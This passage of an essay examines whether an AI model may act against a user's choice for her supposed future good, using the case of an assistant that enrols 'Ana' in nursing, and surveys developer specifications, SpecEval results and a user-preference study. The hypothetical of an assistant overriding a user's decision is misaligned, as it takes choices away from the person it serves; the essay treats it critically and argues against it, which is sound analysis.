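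Sometimes a person would be grateful later for only one of the choices that others could make for them, but even this may not justify making that choice. Suppose a father forces his daughter to marry at 18. She comes to believe that a wife's highest duty is to obey, and at 40 she is grateful to him. If he had let her choose, she would have stayed single and never wished that he had forced her. Her gratitude does not show that he was entitled to force her, because it depends on values that she acquired through the marriage and would have rejected at 18.

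Howard still gives future approval some weight. It seems to count for more when it comes from something the person already cares about. The man on the bridge will be glad because he wanted to live all along. If Ana has wanted to be a nurse since her teens, her gratitude in ten years would be some evidence that the assistant had served her own aim. But if her gratitude came from a love of hospital life she acquired on the wards, it would show only that she had become someone who approves of what the assistant did.

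Being glad that something happened is also different from thinking that the person who caused it acted rightly. A woman whose taxi driver takes her to the wrong airport may miss a plane that crashes. She will be glad of his mistake for the rest of her life, but he was still careless. Ana could love nursing and still blame the assistant for enrolling her.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and neither document would allow the assistant to enrol Ana. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of the five is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

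In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the most relevant passage. OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, rather than follow instructions only literally or aim at immediate approval. For example, a model can point out that someone may later regret sending an angry email. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism or worse, and it should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". This comes close to rejecting both the second premise and hypothetical consent. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

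OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before this revision, explained that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, which it doesn't want its models to pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey according to what is good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everyone who used them. The company also committed to optimising answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

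Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, dated January 2026, gives more weight to the model's own judgement. Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing and also to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". Like OpenAI, they warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. They call paternalism and moralising disrespectful, and admit that balancing users' well-being against their autonomy is difficult.

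Anthropic's rule about reliance on Claude uses something like an informed-desire test. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can supply it. The case is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in her interest. If Ana did enrol and then asked Claude to write her essays, it might suggest working through them together. Claude would be acting on a view of her good, but only in choosing what help to offer, and she could still insist or go elsewhere.

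Models do not always follow their written rules. OpenAI describes its Spec as a target that its models do not yet fully meet. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, since replaced by newer ones, against earlier rules. When a developer's own model judged the answers, Anthropic's models followed their developer's rules about 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. Some of the failures were arguably the fault of the rules. OpenAI's rule on imminent danger told models not to be prescriptive and to give only generic advice, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to resuscitate someone.

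### Who sets the aims, and what users say they want

*Positive Alignment*, by Laukkonen and colleagues, including contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that avoiding harm and following instructions are not enough. They compare a good AI system to a doctor or lawyer, whom people consult for better judgement than their own while keeping the final choice, and call this scaffolded autonomy. Unlike Yudkowsky, who hoped to extrapolate what humanity would want, they do not assume that people's ideas of flourishing would converge. They want users and communities to choose what their systems aim at. Some might choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, and others one that supports their long-term development.

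They say several questions remain neglected. It is unclear which values such systems should promote and who should specify them, whether developers, companies that deploy the systems, institutions, communities or individual users. It is also unclear how users could meaningfully consent, and how to train and test the systems without producing manipulation, flattery or uniform moralising.

Consent is especially difficult where preferences have adapted. If Ana believes she was never the studying type, she may pick the assistant that never questions her, and the choice meant to protect her autonomy would also preserve the influence of her brother's remark. Defaults raise a similar problem. Enoch's standard example of a nudge is a pension scheme that people join unless they opt out, which works because most people stay with the default. If a company made the assistant that promotes flourishing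 its default, most users would have it without choosing it.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) provides some evidence about what users would choose. In the study, 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries each wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. Influencing users was the trait they most often rejected. Eighteen per cent (265 people) opposed it, 12 wanted it and 5 had mixed views. Many said that an AI should leave decisions to the human.

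The 18 per cent includes people who complained only about political or cultural bias, so the share who objected to influence on their own decisions may be smaller. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers agreed only moderately about which values the answers expressed. More than 1,200 respondents did not mention influence, but the question did not ask about it, and the answers were short and probably reflected whatever came to mind first. Nobody asked respondents about a case in which they were about to make a serious mistake. Someone who wants an AI to leave decisions to her might still want it to stop a payment to a fraudster.

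Some respondents also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. For instance, they wrote that it should never sound human unless the user asked it to. A similar rule about influence would forbid an assistant from arguing with a user about her own life unless she had asked it to.
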